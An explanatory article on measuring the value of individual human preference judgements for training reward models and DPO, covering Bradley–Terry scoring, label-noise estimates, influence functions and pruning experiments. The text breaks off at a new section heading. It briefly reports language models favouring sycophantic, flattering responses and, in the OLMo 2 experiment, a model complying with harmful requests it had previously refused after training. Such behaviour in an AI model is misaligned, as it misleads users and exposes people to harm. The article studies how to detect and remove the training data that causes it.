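# Measuring the value of individual human preference judgements for training and evaluating AI models

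## What is a preference judgement, and what makes one more valuable than another?

A preference judgement is one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train language models towards answers that people like better, and public leaderboards use them to rank finished models. Both normally give every judgement the same weight. Researchers in data valuation, a branch of machine learning, ask whether all judgements should count equally. They score a data point, the annotator who supplied it (a paid worker, an expert or a leaderboard user) or a whole data source by its contribution to a stated outcome.

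*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and advises checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. For training, this becomes a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The pair doesn't record how much better the annotator found GPT-4's answer, or whether the advice about sources helped or annoyed them.

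On a leaderboard, the same choice would be a vote, counted as a win for GPT-4 over Flan-T5-XXL. In Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, a user puts one question to two anonymous models, votes for the better response and only then learns which models they were (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). The platform's operator later released 140,000 of these conversations. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, each record contains the two models' names, the conversation and one of four outcomes: a win for either model, a tie, or a verdict that both responses were bad.

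### From choices to scores

Training and ranking share a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{where } m = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

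Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r(x, y)$ the score of response $y$ to that prompt, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward margin $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. At a margin of 0, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen. A margin of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose $y_w$. At a margin of 4, it predicts about 98 in 100.

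Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so judgements can only reveal differences between scores. The same is true of a leaderboard, which scores models instead of responses. LMArena therefore fixes one model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1114 and scores the others relative to it.

A reward model is a neural network that learns $r$ from preference pairs. Usually it is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over $n$ preference pairs:

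$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

A pair with a margin of 1 adds about 0.31 to the sum. Had the annotator chosen the other response, the margin would be −1 and the pair would add 1.31. The loss also becomes steeper as the margin falls (its slope has size $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.73 at −1), so a judgement that contradicts the model's current scores changes them more than one that confirms them. A surprising but correct judgement has the same effect as an accidental click with the same margin. Once the reward model is ready, developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

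Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Its loss has the same shape:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

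The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The model in training assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$, and a frozen copy from before training assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin, which replaces the difference between two reward-model scores and is computed from the language model's own probabilities. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit margin is then $0.5 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) = 0.69$, which gives an implied probability of two in three that an annotator makes this choice.

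### Three meanings of "high-signal"

People who work with preference data like to speak of high-signal judgements. The phrase covers at least three properties, and they often come apart.

We assess a comparison's informativeness before anyone answers it. If a reward model scores two responses equally, both choices are equally likely and the answer carries one bit, the most that a choice between two options can carry. If the model scores one response 4 points higher, that response has a predicted 98% chance of being chosen, and the answer carries only 0.13 bits on average. These figures are upper limits on what the model can learn. It may score two responses equally because it has not yet learnt what people like or because people have no preference between them, and in the second case the answer teaches it almost nothing.

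A preference judgement is trustworthy if the recorded label matches what the annotator would choose on careful reflection. Skim-reading or misunderstanding the instructions makes a judgement less trustworthy. Judgements whose labels don't match are label noise. When two annotators report their views faithfully but choose differently, their disagreement isn't label noise, because neither has made a mistake.

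Contribution is about what happens to a stated outcome when the judgement goes into the training set. The simplest definition is the leave-one-out value, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

$$\text{LOO}(d) = v(\theta_{\mathcal{D}}) - v(\theta_{\mathcal{D} \setminus \{d\}})$$

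One way to measure the value of a judgement $d$ is to train one model on the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and another on everything except $d$, then subtract the second model's utility from the first's. The utility function $v$ can be whatever measure one chooses, such as accuracy on held-out judgements. Doing this exactly for 5,000 preference pairs takes 5,001 training runs, so researchers use influence scores to estimate the difference from gradients.

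The question about the South African president does well on trustworthiness, because the annotator can look up the answer and would choose the same way tomorrow. But a reward model that already scores the correct answer higher by a margin of 4 learns almost nothing from the annotator's choice, and if the training set holds hundreds of similar factual comparisons, leaving this one out has no measurable effect.

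In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, Lambert asks his students to compare two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other from GPT-4o. A reward model might well score the poems equally, which would make the annotator's answer as uncertain as possible. The annotator might also choose differently at another time. Even a considered choice can do harm by the third measure. If an annotator sincerely prefers the looser poem, but the held-out judgements come from people who like regular rhyme, training on the annotator's label lowers the model's accuracy even though the label is faithful.

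### Value for what, and for which model?

The result in the goldfish example depends on who supplied the held-out judgements, and contribution always depends on context in this way. *Data Shapley* (2019), which brought the Shapley value (a rule from game theory for sharing credit) to training data, states that a data point's value depends on the learning algorithm, the evaluation metric and the other points in the training set. A point with no value in one context may therefore be very valuable in another.

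The choice of metric affects which judgements count as valuable. A reward model's accuracy on held-out judgements is a convenient metric, but the developer only uses the reward model to produce a good language model. Lambert describes reward-model accuracy as a proxy for a proxy. A judgement could raise it without changing the final model's behaviour. For a leaderboard, the natural utility is whether the models end up in the right order.

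There is some direct evidence that the value of a preference pair depends on the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues computed influence-based scores for pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using two small language models from different families, and concluded that a pair which benefits one model may harm another. They therefore argue against the common practice of cleaning a dataset once with an outside judge and treating the result as good data for every model. The scores only estimate what retraining would do, so the finding depends on how accurate they are, but the idea is hard to dispute in principle because a model cannot gain much from a pair that teaches what it has already learnt.

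A judgement's value depends on the rest of the data. If a dataset contains the same judgement twice, removing one copy hardly affects the trained model's performance, while removing both may lower it considerably. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) describes a commercial version of this problem. A seller computes a high value for a data point within their own dataset and charges accordingly, but the buyer adds the point to a different dataset, where that value may no longer make sense. A judgement's trustworthiness, meaning whether the annotator meant what the record shows, does not change when someone else trains on it.

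### What judgements cost, and how noisy they are

These differences in value matter mainly because judgements are expensive and imperfect. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human preference data costs around half a million dollars, and says that much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. He also says that few teams have the capacity to make full use of the data they buy.

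The often-cited estimate that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled a table of rates from earlier papers rather than measuring the figure. Most of those rates concern AI judges and reward models. The entry for human annotators, 19–37%, comes from Zheng and colleagues. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025), for instance, cites the 20–40% figure as an estimate for the data that developers use to align language models.

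Zheng and colleagues reported agreement between people. On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, two randomly selected annotators agreed 81% of the time when neither declared a tie, and 63% of the time when ties counted as a third answer. The 19% and 37% that Gao and colleagues call noise are the corresponding rates of disagreement. Gao and colleagues define noise as departure from a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts, and attribute the figures to crowd workers, but the annotators were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the original paper classes as experts. The 37% includes cases where one person saw a tie and the other a narrow win. Even the 19% overstates the error rate. If every comparison had a right answer and each annotator independently missed it with probability $e$, two annotators would disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, and 19% disagreement would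 put $e$ at about 11%. The error rate is lower still if some of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

So the 20–40% estimate is best read as a summary of how often various judges disagreed around 2023. Newer agreement figures are not very different. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports close to 80% agreement between human annotators.

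The experiments by Gao and colleagues have held up better than the number in their abstract. The researchers treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped a controlled share of them, and trained a smaller language model on the result with DPO. They then used the same reward model to compare the smaller model's outputs with those from before training. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise and made the model worse only when the labels were random. Because the correct preferences were set by design, the experiments show how noise affects training, but not how much noise real datasets contain.

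Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tried to estimate that amount for five public datasets with Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels which a classifier's predictions contradict. The spread is enormous:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
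| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 47.77% |

No person re-checked the flagged items, and a weak classifier will contradict many correct labels. The 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, is doubtful for another reason. Pan and colleagues work with single responses, and their count of 321,600 samples is about double the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues give for Anthropic's data. The classifier probably had to guess whether a response was the chosen one without seeing the other response in the pair. A good response can lose to a better one, so many of those flags may not reflect annotators' mistakes.

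Asking the same person twice gets closer to measuring label noise, because it removes differences between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had rated near-identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases, or 19.9%. One annotator had given the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the share was 35.7%, but some of the matched prompts differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Among the prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. An annotator whose ratings vary by 15 points may still choose the same response every time in a side-by-side comparison, so the share of pairwise choices that people would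 reverse if asked again could be well below these figures.

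## How much does one judgement change a reward model?

A judgement that the annotator would reverse next week is noisy, but the noise only matters to a developer if it affects the trained model. The leave-one-out value measures that effect. To estimate it from gradients, researchers usually base utility on the Bradley–Terry loss over a validation set of held-out judgements, because this loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas accuracy moves in jumps. Utility is then the negative of the validation loss, and the value of a judgement $d$ becomes

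$$\text{LOO}(d) = L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{-d}) - L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-d}$ for those after training without $d$. If the value is positive, the loss rises when $d$ is missing, so $d$ was helpful.

Retraining for every judgement soon becomes impractical as the dataset grows. At an hour per run, 15,000 preference pairs would take one GPU about 20 months, and HH-RLHF has more than ten times as many pairs.

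### From retraining to a formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a shortcut from robust statistics that needs only one trained model. They treat the removal of an item as a change in its weight. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $n$ pairs, so each pair has weight $1/n$. Now give judgement $d$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$:

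$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_d(\theta)\right]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the model we already have. At $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the extra weight cancels the original weight, which removes $d$ from the training set. We want to get from the first model to the second without retraining.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every value of $\varepsilon$:

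$$\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_d(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_d = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_d$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The equation tells us how the best parameters start to move as $d$ gains weight. By the chain rule, the validation loss moves with them:

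$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_d$$

Removing $d$ changes its weight by $-1/n$. Multiplying the derivative by that amount gives the estimate

$$\text{LOO}(d) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}(d), \qquad \text{where } \mathcal{I}(d) = \nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_d$$

$\mathcal{I}(d)$ is the influence score, and higher means more helpful. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because it describes the effect of giving an item more weight. Much of the work on preference data keeps their sign, so in that work the most harmful pairs score highest.

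The training gradient $\nabla \ell_d$ describes how the judgement affects the parameters. Its size is proportional to the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.02 at a reward margin of 4 and 0.73 at −1, so a judgement that contradicts the model's prediction can have about forty times the influence of one the model already predicts. Koh and Liang warn that outliers can dominate the parameters for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues developed a truncated influence function to limit extreme scores.

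The validation gradient $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ describes which parameter changes would affect the loss on held-out judgements. If none of those judgements is about poetry, even a sound training judgement that changes only the scores of poems has no influence.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose one parameter controls how much the reward model favours long responses and another controls how much it favours rhyme. If thousands of training pairs bear on length and only a few on rhyme, the training loss might have a curvature of 0.2 for the length parameter and 0.002 for the rhyme parameter. A judgement whose two gradients multiply to 0.01 would then have an influence of 0.05 if it acts on length and 5 if it acts on rhyme. The influence on rhyme is larger because few other judgements constrain that parameter.

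Koh and Liang showed that this last factor, the Hessian, matters by training a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful. They also tested the full formula on all ten digits by retraining the model without each of the 500 most influential training images, one at a time. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions.

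That check used logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, as the derivation requires. Neural networks don't meet this condition. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

### Four judgements about a rhyme

The whole calculation fits into a model with one parameter. Suppose four annotators each compare a rhyming poem with one that doesn't rhyme, and the reward model scores a poem at $\theta$ if it rhymes and at 0 if it doesn't. Three annotators choose the rhyming poem, which gives a feature difference of +1 between the chosen and rejected responses. The fourth chooses the other poem, for a difference of −1. The average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability for the rhyming poem equals the observed share:

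$$\sigma(\theta) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\theta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

At this point each agreeing judgement has a loss gradient of $-(1 - 0.75) = -0.25$ and the dissenting one has a gradient of $+0.75$. The Hessian is a single number, $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. Let the validation set contain one judgement, from someone who also chose the rhyming poem. Its gradient is −0.25, so the influence scores are

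$$\mathcal{I}(\text{agreeing}) = \frac{(-0.25)(-0.25)}{0.1875} = +0.33, \qquad \mathcal{I}(\text{dissenting}) = \frac{(-0.25)(0.75)}{0.1875} = -1.0$$

Dividing by $n = 4$ gives the predicted effect of removing each judgement. The model is small enough that we can also refit it without each judgement in turn and measure the true effect.

| Judgement removed | Influence score | Predicted change in validation loss | True change |
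|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three that agree | +0.33 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| The dissenting one | −1.0 | −0.25 | −0.29 |

Both predictions have the right sign and rank the judgements correctly, but both are too small. The prediction for the dissenter is surprisingly accurate. Without that judgement, all the remaining data favour rhyme, so the training loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows without limit, whereas the formula predicts that $\theta$ will rise by only 1. But the validation loss can't fall below zero, so it drops by 0.29, close to the predicted 0.25.

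The dissenting judgement counts as harmful only because the validation judgement matches the majority. If the held-out annotator had preferred the poem without a rhyme, the dissenting judgement would score +3.0 and each of the other three −1.0. If the validation set had the same three-to-one split as the training set, its average gradient would be zero and all four judgements would have zero influence. The dissenter's label is the same in every case, and the calculation does not depend on whether that annotator was careless or dislikes rhyme.

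The scores in the table also add up to zero ($3 \times 0.33 - 1.0$). This always happens at an exact minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. So if a dataset contains any helpful judgements by this measure, it must contain harmful ones too, even if every annotator was careful. Developers usually stop training before the exact minimum, so the gradients cancel only approximately.

One judgement also matters less as the dataset grows. With thirty annotators for the rhyme and ten against, the influence scores stay the same, but we divide them by 40, so removing one dissenter should lower the loss by only 0.025. With the same three-to-one split among 15,000 judgements, the predicted drop is about 0.00007. Researchers therefore use influence scores mainly to rank judgements, and then act on hundreds or thousands of them together.

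### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with eight billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries. The first way to shrink it is to include only the parameters that fine-tuning changes. Many developers fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices called adapters. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used LoRA to train a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, which left 42 million parameters to consider. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used a one-billion-parameter model with about 1.2 million adapter parameters, or 0.12% of its weights. At four bytes per entry, even the smaller of these Hessians would take up nearly six terabytes, and the larger seven petabytes.

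The score requires only the product $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, not the Hessian itself. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient and doesn't require writing out the matrix. The conjugate gradient method starts with a guess at the product, multiplies the guess by $H$, compares the result with $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ and corrects the guess, repeating until the two nearly agree. After that, scoring each training pair takes one gradient and one dot product. Koh and Liang used this method in 2017, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias applied it to preference pairs. They also added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a step called damping, to ensure that a solution existed.

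Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid the repeated corrections. They first replace the Hessian with an average built from the gradients $g_i$ of the individual training items, a standard substitution for losses of this kind. Then they swap the order of two operations and average the inverses where the exact formula inverts the average:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

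Here $\lambda$ is the damping constant. Each inverse on the right has a simple closed form, so the influence score reduces to dot products between gradients. For a layer with $D$ parameters, memory use is proportional to $D$, compared with $D^2$ for the exact calculation.

The two sides of the approximation aren't equal in general. In the four-judgement model, with the amount of damping that Kwon and colleagues recommend, the left side is 4.8 and the right side is 9.7, so DataInf would double every influence score. The ranking would stay the same because the model has only one parameter. With many parameters, the error can be larger in some directions than in others, which can change the ranking. Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows with the square of a layer's parameter count, so the method is best suited to small adapters. They compared it with exact influence scores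 on four text-classification tasks, using a fairly small language model and adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4 (the rank sets an adapter's size). DataInf was closer to the exact scores than the competing methods were, though its accuracy generally fell as the rank rose. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a far larger model, where a comparison with exact scores is impossible.

DataInf still needs the gradient of every training pair. In Min and colleagues' model, each gradient takes up 160 megabytes, or 15.6 terabytes for 100,000 pairs. Min and colleagues therefore compress each gradient to 256 kilobytes. They shuffle its 42 million entries, multiply each entry by +1 or −1 at random, divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the numbers in each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs. Products of unrelated entries then tend to cancel, so the dot product of two compressed gradients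 stays close to that of the originals. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours and scoring them took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. The compressed scores detected biased labels about as well as the uncompressed ones.

Gradient similarity, the option that needs the least compute, drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training and validation gradients. This is equivalent to assuming that the training loss curves equally in all directions, so the judgements about length and rhyme would get the same score despite their curvatures of 0.2 and 0.002.

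### Finding biased judgements

Min and colleagues tested their scores on 15,000 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF where annotators chose the more helpful response. They planted errors so that they would know which labels to look for. In one experiment, they picked 20% of the pairs and switched the label to the longer response wherever the annotator had preferred the shorter one, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. In the other, they flipped 4.17% of labels to favour the more sycophantic response, the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. They measured sycophancy using ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, not far below the 0.62 between two human raters.

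To score the pairs, Min and colleagues built validation sets with the opposite tendency. The length experiment used 2,629 held-out judgements in which the annotator chose the shorter response, and the sycophancy experiment used 171 in which the annotator chose the less sycophantic one. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a random unflipped one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

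| Basis for flagging a pair | AUC, length bias | AUC, sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation pairs as a group | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from similar validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The influence scores also detected more flips than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same false alarm rate. Those models were given a few examples and picked the more helpful response in each pair. They date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

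Even with an AUC of 0.8, someone checking the labels by hand would face many false alarms. Catching 80% of the length flips means also flagging 34% of the unflipped pairs. Of the roughly 5,500 pairs flagged, fewer than 800, or about one in seven, have a flipped label. For sycophancy, catching 80% means flagging 51% of the unflipped pairs. Influence functions can do much better on easier data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of the wrong labels on images of handwritten digits with less than 1% false alarms, although the separation was much less clear on chest X-rays.

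The table also omits an obvious baseline, a rule that flags every pair whose chosen response is longer. This rule would catch every planted length flip, because the chosen response is longer in all of them. In the held-out data, annotators chose the longer response 57% of the time. If the training data are similar, the rule would also flag about 61% of the unflipped pairs, for an AUC of about 0.69. Influence scores beat that, but by much less than they beat the published baselines.

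The result depends heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues scored the same training pairs against held-out judgements that favoured the longer response, the AUC fell to 0.202. Reversing the ranking would raise it to about 0.8, so the scores still distinguished the flipped pairs from the rest. But the flipped pairs now looked like the helpful ones, as the dissenter does when the validation judgement takes the other side. The full validation set, which mixes both kinds of judgement, still gave useful results, but the targeted sets worked better.

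The validation set can also fail if it differs too much from the training data. Min and colleagues tried a validation set of 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are more varied and whose responses come from a newer model, again keeping only pairs in which the shorter response was better. The AUC dropped from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as using the reward model's confidence. The size of the validation set mattered less, since about 50 well-matched judgements were enough for length bias and about 100 for sycophancy.

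The researchers then turned to the original labels, with nothing planted. They took the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones, hid the labels, shuffled the responses and had four people choose the more helpful response or declare a tie. Two of the four had co-written the paper.

| Pairs reviewed | Reviewers preferred the rejected response | Reviewers agreed with the label | Tie |
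|---|---|---|---|
| Length, most harmful scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, most harmful scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Min and colleagues call the pairs in the first column of figures mislabelled, and some clearly are. In one, a person locked out of their car asks whom to call. The chosen response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, and the rejected one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. But the reviewers also disagreed with a third of the randomly chosen labels in the sycophancy data, and a second opinion about helpfulness can't separate mistakes from differences in taste. The scores are good for finding pairs to recheck, but a developer who flipped the 100 most suspicious length labels without looking would have reversed 38 that the reviewers thought were right.

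Min and colleagues tested automatic flipping on the data with planted errors by reversing the labels with the most harmful scores and retraining the reward model. In the length experiment, flipping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on the validation judgements that favoured short responses from 49.9% to 64.1%, but lowered it on those that favoured long responses from 44.9% to 38.1%. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was 47% before the flips and 49% after, so neither reward model did better than chance. The sycophancy result was more encouraging. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on one set and fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on the other, and combined accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. In both experiments, however, they measured the improvement on the same judgements they had used to select the flips, which favours the method.

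### Using the scores to correct an annotator

Annotators might also use influence scores to learn how their choices differ from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert, Alice, who has time to label only about 430 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both base their choices on four HelpSteer2 ratings (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) but weight them differently. Alice puts most weight on correctness and slightly penalises verbosity. The researchers tried five versions of Bob, one of which gives verbosity and complexity almost three times the weight of correctness. On average, the five versions made the same choice as Alice on 73% of Bob's pairs.

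They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each label by its influence on the loss for Alice's judgements. They then split Bob's pairs at the median score and fitted a linear classifier on the four ratings to separate the helpful half from the harmful half. The classifier's weights became Bob's new labelling strategy. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, but the reward model's accuracy improved by only 2.2 points. The same procedure based on distances from Alice's validation pairs lowered his agreement with her.

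The median split is crude. Bob disagrees with Alice on 27% of the pairs, but the procedure treats 50% of the pairs as harmful, so Alice would have given the same label as Bob on at least 46% of the harmful half. The classifier can still recover something close to her weights because it only needs the halves to differ on average.

The experiment assumes that Alice and Bob would give every response the same four ratings and differ only in how they weight them. Real experts often see errors that a novice misses, and better weights would not help the novice notice them. The simulated Bob also adopts his new strategy immediately and applies it without mistakes. A person would have to work out what went wrong from a manageable number of examples. Min and colleagues list these limitations and call the experiment a proof of concept.

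### Removing the most harmful judgements

In a more practical test of influence scores, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the pairs with the worst scores and trained again. They used TL;DR, a dataset in which annotators choose between two summaries of the same text. To save computing time, they discarded every pair in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left about 8,500 pairs. They also discarded the original texts, so the reward model had no basis for scoring a summary's accuracy, and a judgement that was correct given the original text could look like noise.

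They scored the pairs against 100 validation judgements and tested the retrained models on 1,000 others, which avoids the overlap in Min and colleagues' retraining experiment. Removing the worst 10% of pairs gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. With 1,000 test judgements, the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about three percentage points either way. When they used influence scores to remove 15% of the data, the model did about as well as with the full dataset, so the method may be more useful for saving training time than for improving the reward model.

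Gradient similarity was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence scores at finding helpful ones, even though it takes less compute. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the top 30% by influence score lowered accuracy only to about 56%. They suggest that helpful pairs teach the model about areas where it has learnt little and the training loss is fairly flat, so the Hessian adds nothing, while harmful pairs contradict what the model has learnt from the other data and lie where the loss is steep.

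This explanation is speculative, and another of their results is hard to reconcile with it. The two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were worst but hardly at all about which were best. If their lists of harmful pairs were so similar, removing either list should have had a similar effect. The apparent advantage of influence scores in finding harmful pairs could be chance, since the differences were a few percentage points on one small dataset.

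In a larger experiment, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that gradient similarity can identify harmful pairs when the harm is specific. The experiment used OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers had published all 378,341 preference pairs used for its DPO training. The labels came from GPT-4o, not from people. After training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused. Xiao and Aranguri built a validation set of 150 prompts that triggered this behaviour, ranked all the training pairs by how much they appeared to contribute to it, removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the model.

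Besides gradient similarity, the researchers tried a method that needs no gradients. They ran both responses in a pair through the model and recorded the difference in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They ranked pairs by how closely this difference resembled the one between harmful and harmless responses to the 150 prompts. In a third method, a language model rated how toxic the two responses were. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful after retraining and the estimated cost of ranking the whole dataset. With no pairs removed, 7.6% of responses were harmful.

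| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | – |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | $320 |
| Activation similarity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | $30 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | $500 |

Removing the 3,000 pairs with the highest gradient similarity, less than 1% of the dataset, halved the rate of harmful responses. The advantage shrank when Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000. They suspect this is because gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes unreliable for pairs less like the validation examples. The random rows vary by 1.5 percentage points, so smaller differences between methods may reflect variation between training runs. The test also covers only one behaviour in one family of models. It is easier in one respect than finding poor judgements in general, because many of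 the top-ranked pairs shared an obvious fault: the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it.

Gradient-based scores still require too much computation to be practical in many cases, because the work grows with the size of both the training set and the set of examples to score against. *Influcoder* (2026) proposes computing the gradient rankings for a target model and training a small text-encoding model to reproduce them. It is intended for filtering toxic data and tracing factual claims to their sources, and neither task involves judging which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer.

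## Which pairs teach a model most: the clear ones, the hard ones or those in between?

Reward margins take much less computation than gradients, because a model only has to process the two responses. Many researchers therefore use margins to choose training pairs, but they disagree about which pairs to keep. Some keep pairs in which the chosen response scores much higher than the other, some keep pairs that are hard for the model, and Zhang and colleagues keep pairs with margins in the middle of the range.

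Studies also measure different margins. An external margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses, while an implicit margin comes from a language model's probabilities. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) computed both for UltraFeedback and found that they were only weakly correlated. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one, meaning that the reward model preferred the rejected response.

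### Clear pairs

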